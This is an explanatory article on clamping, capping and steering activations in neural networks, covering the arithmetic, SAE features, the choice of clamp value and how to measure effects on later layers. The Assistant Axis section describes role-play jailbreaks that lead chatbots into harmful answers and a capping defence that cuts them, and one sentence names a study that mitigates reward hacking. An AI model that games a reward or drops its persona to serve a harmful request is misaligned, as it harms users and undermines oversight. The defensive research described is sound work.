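# What clamping activations does to a neural network's internal representations, and how to rule out other explanations

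## What clamping an activation means

Clamping is a method for studying the inside of a neural network. A researcher runs the network on some input, overwrites one of the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The researcher compares the result with a clean run, in which the network processes the same input without intervention. In the best-known case, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

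### Activations, directions and features

An activation is a number, or a vector (an ordered list) of numbers, that a network computes internally for a given input. Weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one input to the next. Most clamping experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The model uses the representation in this stream to pick its next token, so editing the stream changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) explains. A normalisation layer usually rescales the vector to a standard size before a component receives it, so the vector's proportions matter more than its length.

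Each layer contains a block of neurons called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to produce a single number. The simplest clamp overwrites that number.

Researchers often want to clamp something that no single neuron carries. An activation vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length one, and researchers can measure how far the point lies along any direction, including those that don't match a neuron's axis. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a layer of n dimensions can represent many more than n features, because a high-dimensional space has room for many more than n directions that are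 almost at right angles to each other. If so, one neuron will contribute to many features. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they extracted with their smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Researchers disagree about how far this rules out neurons as units of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as learned features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in one open language model have a single role, or one role whose effects far outweigh those of the others, though some do have several. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the jumbled neurons of early image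 models. Part of the disagreement comes from whether one looks at what makes a neuron fire or at what it adds to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also on one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The triggers are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name John to the stream. A clamp acts on what a neuron adds, so for clamping it is more useful to describe a neuron by its output than by its triggers. The dispute affects the choice of what to clamp but not the arithmetic, since a neuron is a direction that lies along one axis.

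### Four interventions on one vector

Let h be an activation vector and v a direction of length one. The component of h along v is the dot product h·v, the sum of the products of their matching entries. If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. None of the four interventions changes this remainder.

| Intervention | Formula | Setting | New vector | Component along v | Length |
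|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.24 |
| Clamp to c | h + (c − h·v)v | c = 5 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 5.10 |
| Add | h + αv | α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 5.10 |
| Cap at τ | h − max(0, h·v − τ)v | τ = 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Replace with the value from another input | h + (a·v − h·v)v | a = (1, 3) | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | 3.16 |

Clamping replaces the existing component with c. Setting c to 0 leaves only the remainder, (0.8, −0.6). This is directional ablation, one of several operations called ablation that aim to remove a component's contribution.

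Addition, which most of the literature calls steering, gives the same result as the clamp in the table only because the starting component of 2 plus the added 3 equals the clamped value of 5. At another token the activation might be (3.2, 2.6), whose component along v is 4. The clamp again produces (3.8, 3.4), while addition produces (5, 5), with a component of 7. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on speech synthesis, compares clamping to closed-loop control and addition to open-loop control. The clamp measures the current value and corrects it, whereas addition gives the same push whatever the current value is. When a model generates a long output, the pushes can compound because each step builds on earlier steps that have already been shifted.

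The two methods may perform similarly in practice. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) found no essential difference between them in its steering tests, but steering tests score the model's output. To relate a change in later layers to a feature's value, a researcher needs to know that value, and a clamp keeps it the same at every token.

A cap is a one-sided clamp that sets either an upper or a lower limit. The version in the table stops the component from rising above τ. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) stop it from falling below τ, using h − min(0, h·v − τ)v. Their direction v separates a chatbot's default persona from the other characters it can play, and the cap keeps the model from drifting away from the default. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the lower limit a floor and uses "cap"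 only for the upper one, so readers should check the formula to see which limit is meant. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) use a threshold and a separate, higher target. If a token's component is below the threshold, they raise it to the target, and they leave other tokens unchanged.

The last row of the table is activation patching along a direction, in the form given in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). The researcher runs the network on a second input, records its activation a, and replaces h's component along v with a's. This is in effect a clamp whose value comes from a real run, so the network does produce the value 3. It may not produce the whole vector (2.6, 1.8), because the component along v comes from one input and the rest comes from another.

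### Clamping a feature of a sparse autoencoder

The formulas need a direction v, and one common source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. With dᵢ for the decoder directions, scaled to length one, b for a constant vector and e for the error term, the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce,

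x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e.

The error term e is seldom small. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had between one million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so e may account for up to about a third of it.

To clamp feature i, the researcher encodes x, sets the coefficient fᵢ to a chosen value c, decodes the altered coefficients, adds back the original error term and passes the sum to the next layer. Templeton and colleagues did this at every token position. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, followed the same procedure in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, with a feature linked to refusing harmful requests. Without the error term, the network would receive a different vector even if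 no feature had changed, and a comparison with the clean run would mix the clamp's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error. For this reason, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

With the error term in place, everything except the clamped feature cancels, and the procedure comes down to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ.

This has the same form as the clamp in the table, except that the number subtracted is fᵢ, the encoder's estimate, which need not equal the component x·dᵢ. Suppose that x is (2, 1) as before, that dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and that the encoder gives fᵢ = 0.5. Clamping the feature to 3.5 adds 3dᵢ and yields (3.8, 3.4), whose component along dᵢ is 5. The 3.5 therefore refers to the SAE's coefficient, and the same clamp value in two papers may correspond to edits of different sizes. When the feature is inactive, fᵢ is zero and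 the clamp adds c times dᵢ, which is the same as steering. The encoder never gives a negative value, but a researcher can set c below zero, which adds a negative multiple of the direction. Researchers usually set c to a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, and the range that works varies from feature to feature.

### Activations change, weights do not

Clamping activations at inference (the ordinary running of a trained model) changes which features are active and how strongly, but it doesn't change the weights. Once the clamp is removed, the same input gives the same activations as before. So a report that a clamp at inference "changed the model's features" can only mean that it changed their activations. The features the network has learned can change only if the clamp is present during training, when the weights adjust to it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing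 Persona Subspace* (2026) separates the two cases by removing a set of directions throughout training and lifting the intervention before any evaluation, so that the results reflect the learned weights.

### What a clamping experiment may be meant to show

Researchers clamp activations to support three kinds of claims: that the output depends on an activation, that later representations depend on it, and that the network normally uses the feature for a certain purpose. An experiment by Templeton and colleagues shows how these claims differ. One feature of Claude 3 Sonnet is active on code that adds numbers. The researchers clamped it to five times its maximum while the model worked out what a short program that multiplied 1 by 2 would print. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

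The answer differs from the clean run and the clamp is the only thing that changed, so it is hard to doubt that the output depends on this activation. This is a modest claim, however. O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature "mediates" a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour, and that other features may mediate the behaviour too.

A claim about later representations needs measurements from inside the network. The wrong answer implies that something changed between the clamped layer and the output, but it doesn't show which features changed, in which layers, or whether they have anything to do with addition. An unchanged output doesn't rule out internal changes either, since an edit can alter an intermediate layer without changing the final result, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural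 Networks*.

The claim about normal use needs the most support because it concerns runs without clamping. The researchers also found that when the model ran real addition code, the feature was among the ten with the strongest attributions, which are estimates of how much each feature contributes to the output on an unmodified run. The feature's activity alone would have been weak evidence, because on two prompts that the same team examined closely, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much removing it mattered was only 0.12. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found a similar gap in two Gemma models, where most features either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and few do both.

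A feature may play no part in ordinary runs even if it differs between inputs in the right way and replacing it has the right effect, as Makelov and colleagues show. Suppose a layer produces (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B, and the weights that follow multiply the first entry by zero, so only the second can affect the output. Let v be the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes. The component along v is 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so giving B the component of A adds 1.41v and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This changes the output, which makes v look like the direction along which the network distinguishes A from B, even though the second entry is zero for both inputs in ordinary runs.

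The same thing happened in a real model given the task of working out which of two people named in a sentence receives an object. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had traced the computation and found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They consider it unlikely that the layer carries the information in two parts that normally cancel, since the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does carry the positions, which they established with further experiments on the mechanism, not just the effect on the output.

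Several other explanations can account for the expected result of a clamp, or for its absence. The clamp may act by changing the vector's norm (its length), by putting the network into an off-distribution state that no real input produces, or by doing general damage. Later layers may compensate for the clamp, as in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), where they write a removed direction back into the stream. The feature may also be mislabeled.

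## Choosing the value at which to clamp

The clamp value largely determines how plausible these rival explanations are, since a value close to the one the network would have computed changes the vector little. Researchers mostly choose among five options: zero, the mean over a dataset, the value from another input, a multiple of the highest recorded value, and a threshold that leaves some tokens unchanged. This choice can determine whether an activation appears indispensable or seems to have no effect.

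### Zero is not neutral

Zero is often the natural value for removing an SAE feature, because nearly all features have a coefficient of zero at any given token, so zero is the feature's usual value. Setting the feature to zero still doesn't remove its direction from the vector entirely. In the earlier example, where the component along dᵢ was 2 and the encoder gave 0.5, it leaves a component of 1.5. For a neuron or a single entry of the residual stream, zero may not be the usual value. If the entry or neuron stays near 50 on every input, clamping it to zero gives later layers a value they have never received.

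*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case called massive activations, which are numbers in the residual stream that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Massive activations always occur in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

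The researchers overwrote these activations in layer 2, where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as normal. They measured the model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the perplexity was 5.47 without a clamp. Setting the four activations to zero raised it to infinity, while setting them to their means left it at 5.47. Average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75% with the zero clamp and was 68.94% with the mean clamp. When the researchers instead zeroed four activations of about median size, performance didn't drop.

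The massive activations vary little relative to their size, which explains much of this. Across 100 sequences, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is 18 standard deviations from its mean. An activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero is well within its normal range. The control therefore rules out that zeroing any four activations does the damage, but it doesn't rule out that the size of the edit does. Each edit in the control was more than ten thousand times smaller than the largest edit in the experiment.

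A zero clamp tests whether the network needs the activation at all, while a mean clamp tests whether the network uses how it varies across inputs. Here the network needs the activation but makes almost no use of its variation. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as biases, constants in the computation that don't depend on the input. A researcher who ran only the zero clamp might well have concluded that they carry vital information about the text.

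Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations. Zeroing them was ruinous in some models and almost harmless in others. These are some of the WikiText perplexities:

| Model | No clamp | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
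| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The figures for LLaMA-2-7B differ somewhat from those of the first study, perhaps because Owen and colleagues put a start-of-text marker before each text and the earlier team by default did not. The mean clamp was safe throughout. For the zero clamp they found no clear sign that would tell a researcher in advance what to expect. Zeroing tends to do more harm in models whose massive activations shoot up in the first layers, stay flat through the middle and drop at the end, but Gemma-7B breaks the pattern. Models of the same family can differ too, as the two Gemma-2 models show: perplexity rose more than twelvefold in the smaller one and by 11% in the larger. So whether zero is safe is something to test in the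 model at hand. (Some training methods keep massive activations from forming in the first place.)

### Which mean

Clamping to the mean worked so well in these experiments because the activations hardly vary, so the mean is almost the same as the value it replaces. Most activations worth studying vary more. If a neuron's activation is near 0 on half of the inputs and near 10 on the other half, its mean is about 5, which may be a value it never takes. Researchers then need separate tests to determine whether the resulting state could occur naturally.

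The mean also depends on which activations are averaged. Owen and colleagues computed separate means for massive activations at the first token and at later tokens, because the two groups differ so much in size that a single mean would have fitted neither. Similarly, if a neuron responds to the topic, language or format of a text, its mean over general web text may be far from its mean over the prompts in the experiment. A description of "mean ablation" is therefore incomplete unless it names the data used to compute the mean.

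### One clamp gives many doses

Researchers usually want to compare two kinds of input, and the clamp value then matters relative to the values those inputs produce. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts this relation on a scale. The researchers had four language models judge factual statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, the researchers clamped one or two neurons that together accounted for a little over half of the model's total effect on the verdict.

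Let a be the neuron's activation on a prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. Let m be the midpoint, (a + a′)/2, and let Δ be the partner's activation minus the prompt's own, a′ − a. A clamp at value v then has the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

If v equals the prompt's own activation, the dose is +1 and the clamp changes nothing. If v is at the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron no longer favours either side. If v equals the partner's activation, the dose is −1 and the swap is complete. A dose below −1 moves the activation past the partner's, and a dose above +1 moves it further from the partner's than it was before the clamp.

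Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then the midpoint m is 4 and Δ = 2 − 6 = −4, so a clamp at zero has a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(−4) = −2. In another pair, the activations are 4.5 and 3.5. The midpoint is again 4, but Δ is only −1, so the same clamp has a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(−1) = −8.

| Clean activations (true, false) | m | Δ for the true statement | Dose of a zero clamp, true statement | Dose of a zero clamp, false statement |
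|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| 4.5, 3.5 | 4 | −1 | −8 | +8 |

The same clamp is therefore a different intervention on each input. As the last column shows, Δ changes sign for the false statement, so the zero clamp has a positive dose and moves the neuron from 2 to 0, further from the value for a true statement. If later layers use a low value as a sign of falsehood, then for half of the prompts the clamp strengthens the signal it was meant to delete.

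The dose is a relative measure, so a large dose does not always mean a large edit. The pair with a dose of −8 receives an edit of 4.5 on its true statement, compared with 6 for the other pair. A dose of −8 also does not mean that an activation of zero is rare for this neuron, since quite different prompts may routinely produce it. Ahmad and colleagues treat doses between −1 and +1 as the natural range, but that range covers only the activations of one pair.

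A mean clamp has the same problem in a milder form. If the reference set contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the dose averages about 0 over all pairs, but individual pairs can have doses far from 0. For example, if a neuron's mean is 4 and a pair has activations of 5.2 and 4.8, the midpoint is 5 and Δ is −0.4, so the mean clamp has a dose of 2 × (5 − 4)/(−0.4) = −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction in their data. Such pairs have a small contrast, so they may have little effect on the average output, but a researcher who sorts pairs by their response to the clamp could easily mistake them for a special group.

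Clamping a neuron to any constant gives it the same value on both prompts, so its activation no longer carries information about which prompt the network is processing. The choice of constant changes only that shared value. From this, and assuming that later components respond linearly, Ahmad and colleagues derive that a constant clamp can remove the part of a component's contribution that differs between the classes and shift the rest, but can't reverse the part that differs. Reversing it requires a different value for each class.

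The formula can be rearranged as v = m − λΔ/2 to give the value that produces a chosen dose. For a dose of −1, the true statements in the two pairs need clamps at 2 and 3.5. A researcher can therefore change the dose in steps and give every pair the same dose at each step. Ahmad and colleagues used eight steps from +1 down to −7. In the three models for which they report verdicts at each step, the average verdict was still correct at −1 and had flipped by −3. Later components responded almost in proportion to the dose between +1 and −1 and levelled off below −1. In the worked example, clamping the true statements at zero gives doses of −2 and −8, both outside the range where the response was almost proportional.

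### A value from another input

Instead of computing a value, a researcher can take one from a run on another input, as in activation patching. One advantage is that the network does produce this value for some input. When the other input is the matched partner, the dose is exactly −1 for every pair.

Many studies draw the donor at random, a method called resample ablation. If the pool holds both classes, a donor from the prompt's own class gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, while a donor from the other class gives a dose near −1 and replaces the signal with the other class's. The average dose is about 0, as with the mean clamp, but hardly any single run has a dose near 0. Ahmad and colleagues measured variances of 1.35 to 2.48, compared with 1 for a fair coin flip between +1 and −1. This spread matters more for a claim about a particular prompt than for an average over thousands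 of runs.

Drawing donors from general text has the same problem as clamping to zero, because many neurons are close to zero on text unrelated to the task. Clamping such a neuron to its value on a random donor amounts to clamping it to zero with some noise added.

### Clamping and adding can have opposite signs

Clamping a feature at 5 lowers its activation by 3 at a token where it was 8 and raises it by 5 at a token where it was 0. The same clamp therefore suppresses the feature at one token and activates it at another. Adding 5 instead would raise the activation by the same amount at both tokens, to 13 and 5.

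| Feature's clean activation | Change from a clamp at 5 | Change from adding 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3 | +5 |
| 2 | +3 | +5 |
| 0 | +5 | +5 |

Averaging over tokens can hide these changes. The clamp changes the activations of 8 and 2 by equal and opposite amounts, so the mean change is zero. A researcher who averages the feature's effect on a later layer over both tokens might see none, because a decrease at one cancels an increase at the other.

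Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition for this reason. One of the study's measures was whether steering a feature shifts the model's output in the same direction across contexts. The study deliberately included contexts where the feature was strongly active, contexts where it was weak or silent, and contexts chosen at random. A clamp would have raised the activation in contexts that started below the clamp value and lowered it in those that started above, so the output could have shifted in opposite directions even if the feature's effect was consistent.

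Addition also has a drawback, because it doesn't let the researcher control the feature's final value. If the feature is at 8 on a token, adding 5 raises it to 13, which may be higher than any value the network has produced. Clamping is better for questions about a particular level of a feature, and addition is better for questions about a change of a particular size.

Clamping an SAE feature to zero never raises it, because its coefficient is never negative, and clamping it at or above its highest value in the data never lowers it. A clamp value in between can raise the feature on some tokens and lower it on others, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately. The same problem arises at zero for a neuron or direction that takes both positive and negative values, since a zero clamp raises the negative values and lowers the positive ones.

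### Multiples of the observed maximum

Researchers often clamp a feature to values outside its natural range to find out what it can make a model do. Templeton and colleagues typically clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's features to between −10 and 10 times each feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data. They usually needed a value outside the observed range to get interesting results. At about 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

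Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum was enough to make the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Another feature is active on many kinds of error in computer code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model reported an error that wasn't there. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on faulty code, the model gave the result that the code would have produced without the bug. These two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because general damage to the network might conceivably produce an invented error message but would be unlikely to produce a correct sum when the sign of the clamp changes.

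Templeton and colleagues suspect that clamping a feature within its observed range has so little effect because it changes only one feature, whereas in ordinary text several features with related meanings are active together. Clamping one feature at ten times its maximum would then substitute for smaller increases in many. The true-or-false experiment is consistent with this explanation, since the clamped neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and giving them the partner's values was not enough to flip the answer. If they are right, a clamp at ten times the maximum shows what a feature's direction can do on its own, but provides little evidence of what the feature contributes at its ordinary level.

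The maximum is also an awkward unit because it is the most extreme value in a sample, so adding data can raise it but not lower it. Suppose two features both have a maximum of 10, but when active the first is usually at 9 and the second at 1. A clamp at five times the maximum sets both to 50, which is about 5.6 times the first feature's usual active value and 50 times the second's. Reporting the typical active value alongside the maximum would make such clamps easier to compare.

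If researchers choose a value for its effect, they can't also use it to test that effect, at least not on the same prompts. In a side experiment, Templeton and colleagues compared features with steering vectors made from one or two examples. They tuned the strength of the steering vectors by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsensical and raising it when nothing changed. This is a sensible way to find a demonstration and a fair way to give a rival method its best chance.

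### A threshold: capping on the Assistant Axis

Some claims are about a range of values, for example that a chatbot misbehaves when some component falls below its normal range. A cap suits such a claim because it changes the component only when the component leaves that range. Lu and colleagues used a cap to stabilise the default persona of two chatbots, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To find their direction v, the Assistant Axis, they took at each layer the mean activation over responses that the model gave as itself, and subtracted the mean over responses in which it fully played one of the characters on a list of 275, such as a ghost or a bard. The cap is the lower limit described earlier, which raises the component h·v to the threshold τ wherever it falls short:

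h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If τ is 3 and the component is 2, the minimum is −1, so the formula adds one unit of v and the component rises to 3.

To choose τ, the researchers recorded the components along the axis of 912,000 responses, some from the default persona and the rest from characters, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful responses and preserving capabilities. It is also close to the average for default responses, so the cap probably affects many ordinary answers. The paper places the default persona near the top of the axis and calls a cap at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th. For a lower limit, that makes sense only if the percentiles are counted from the Assistant end, so anyone copying the threshold should check which end they are counted from.

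Capping had a useful effect only when it was applied to several neighbouring layers at once. Lu and colleagues tried bands of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and of 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at various depths. The best bands were 8 layers in Qwen (layers 46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama (layers 56 to 71 of 80). Within these bands they applied the cap at every token.

The harm test used 1,100 prompts that combine a jailbreak with a question. Each jailbreak tells the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. The capability tests used 541 problems from IFEval (following instructions), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (general knowledge), 1,000 from GSM8k (mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). With the best settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% with no loss of capability. Some settings slightly raised scores on some benchmarks.

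This is a large but partial reduction. Without the cap, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% cut therefore leaves roughly a quarter to a third of the responses harmful, compared with less than 5% when the same models receive the questions without a jailbreak. The researchers also chose the threshold and the layers from a sweep over these same tests, so the 60% figure is the best of many results and may slightly overstate the method's benefit. They then tried the chosen settings on longer conversations, including one with a user who was becoming delusional and one with a user who expressed suicidal thoughts, and the capped models responded more safely in those too.

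A threshold that works for one direction may not work for a similar one. Lu and colleagues also capped activations along the main axis of variation among the characters, whose cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer (identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1). Capping along this axis reduced harmful responses less than capping along the Assistant Axis, and in Qwen the 1st percentile now worked better as a threshold than the 25th.

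Lu and colleagues report only one measurement from inside the network, the component along the axis. They don't report changes in other features or in the norm. In the long conversations, they read the component from a middle layer, which comes before the capped layers in both models. A cap in layer 46 can't alter layer 32 at the same token. It can affect the reading only through the words that the capped model has already written, so the steadier readings show that the conversation drifted less, but they don't measure the cap's direct effect on activations. The experiment supports the claim that the output depends on this component. It remains unknown whether the cap also disturbed features unrelated to the persona, and benchmark scores aren't enough to find out.

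### Matching the value to the claim

The cases above suggest clamping an activation to the value it would have if the difference named in the claim were absent or reversed, and using values outside the observed range only to test claims about what a feature can do.

| Claim | Value | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the way this activation varies between inputs | Mean over a balanced reference set, or the midpoint of each pair | The reference data and the range of doses |
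| The network tells A from B by this activation | The matched partner's value, pair by pair | Results for both directions of the swap |
| This SAE feature contributes to the output when it is active | Zero, on inputs where it is active | How active it was before the clamp |
| This feature can produce a certain behaviour | A rising series that starts within the observed range | The lowest value that works and the value at which the output breaks down |
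| The behaviour appears when a component leaves its normal range | A cap at a percentile of recorded values | The share of tokens that the cap changed |

Zero is missing from the first row because it removes the constant level together with the variation. In LLaMA2-7B the constant level mattered, so clamping to zero would have supported the false claim that the variation did. If a researcher has reason to use both values and the results differ, the difference is itself a finding, because it distinguishes an activation whose constant level the network needs from one that carries information about the input.

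It is best to fix the value before looking at the results, or to tune it on prompts not used in the final test. Where matched pairs exist, computing the doses takes only one clean run per prompt. If the doses range from −2 to −8, as they did for the zero clamp in the worked example, the researcher can replace the constant with a fixed dose before running the experiment.

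## Measuring how later features respond

Changes in later features are easier to interpret when compared with a prediction. A small clamp should change each later feature in proportion to the clamp's size. In experiments, this prediction holds only under some conditions.

### What to record

The basic measurement compares two runs on the same tokens, one clean and one clamped, using activations saved at the clamped layer and several later ones. The tokens are kept the same because a model generating its own text under a clamp soon produces different words from the clean run, and those words also change its activations. In language models that pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, activations before the first clamped token should match the clean run, apart from rounding. If they don't, the code probably has a bug.

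The distance between two activation vectors is the length of their difference. At the clamped layer, the clamp itself determines this distance. For example, clamping the first component of (2, 1) to 5 moves the vector by exactly 3. Only the distances at later layers show how the network responds. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth because every layer adds to them, so it helps to divide each distance by the length of the clean vector before comparing layers.

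Cosine similarity shows whether the direction has changed. Suppose a later layer has the activation (4, 3) in the clean run. If the clamp changes this to (8, 6), the distance between the two activations is 5 but their cosine similarity is 1, and a normalisation layer would remove the difference before the next component receives the vector. If the clamp changes it to (4, −2), the distance is still 5, but the cosine similarity is 0.45 and the next component receives a vector that points in a quite different direction.

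To find which features changed, a researcher can encode both activations with an SAE trained at the later layer and subtract one list of feature values from the other. This gives the change Δuⱼ for each later feature j. A useful report includes how many features changed by more than some threshold, how large the changes were, and how many went up or down. The count depends partly on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest features at each token, so if a clamp brings one feature into the top k, another drops out even if nothing else about it has changed. The SAE's error term is also worth checking, because if it is much larger in the clamped run, part of the change lies outside the SAE's features and won't appear in a list of changed features.

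At the output, the model gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much clamping changes these probabilities. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability in the clean run and q is its probability in the clamped run. It is zero if the two runs give the same probabilities.

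KL divergence can make a network's response to increasingly large clamps look abrupt when it isn't. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a step-like KL curve even when they changed the activations in a straight line just before the logits, where no layers remain that could produce a step. For example, if a model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits and a clamp raises one of them by 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.03. Raising it by 1 gives 0.12, and raising it by 2 gives 0.43. The logit rises steadily, but the divergence is almost flat at first and then climbs. Distances between activations or logits are therefore a better guide to whether a response is abrupt.

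### The first-order prediction

Let φⱼ(h) be the activation of later feature j as a function of the vector h at the clamped layer, with the rest of the input held constant. Its gradient gⱼ is a vector with one entry for each entry of h, giving the rate at which the feature rises as that entry rises. A clamp to c along v changes h by sv, where s = c − h·v is the size of the clamp. If s is small,

Δuⱼ = φⱼ(h + sv) − φⱼ(h) ≈ s(gⱼ·v).

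The change in a later feature is the size of the clamp, s, times the overlap between the clamped direction, v, and the later feature's gradient. For an SAE feature, s is the clamped value minus the original activation, c − fᵢ, and v is the decoder direction dᵢ. Duan derives the same formula for addition, where s is the amount added.

In the earlier example, v was (0.6, 0.8) and the clamp raised the component from 2 to 5, so s is 3. A later feature with gradient (0.5, 0.25) has an overlap of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5 with v, so it should rise by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. One with gradient (0.8, −0.6) has an overlap of 0 and shouldn't change.

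The approximation leaves out terms that grow with s² and higher powers. Testing whether they matter takes little compute. If they don't, doubling s will double the change in each later feature, and reversing the sign of s will reverse that change.

Silent features are an exception, even for small clamps. Most SAE encoders compute a score for each feature and output zero if the score is below a threshold. A feature below the threshold has a gradient of zero, so the formula predicts no change at any clamp size. Suppose the threshold is 0, the score is −0.5, and it rises by 0.3 per unit of clamp. A clamp of size 3 brings the score to 0.4 and switches the feature on. A prediction based on activations therefore misses every feature that the clamp turns on, and nearly all features are silent at any given token. Applying the formula to the scores instead of the activations avoids this problem.

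The formula also suggests why clamping a feature in a crowded part of the dictionary might disturb many others. An SAE has far more directions than the layer has dimensions, so some of them lie close together. Suppose dᵢ has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with a neighbouring direction, and a later feature rises by 1 for each unit along that neighbour. Clamping feature i up by 3 then raises the later feature by 1.2. With a cosine similarity of 0.05, the rise would be 0.15. This assumes that the later feature's gradient points along the neighbour. The argument needs testing, because training could instead produce weights that cancel the overlap, and crowding would then do no harm.

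### Predicting side effects before the intervention

Duan ran such a test on 300 SAE features in each of four language models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan added the decoder direction once, at the last token of 48-token contexts from Wikipedia articles, then measured the change in the logits and in a fixed set of frequently active SAE features between one and four layers later.

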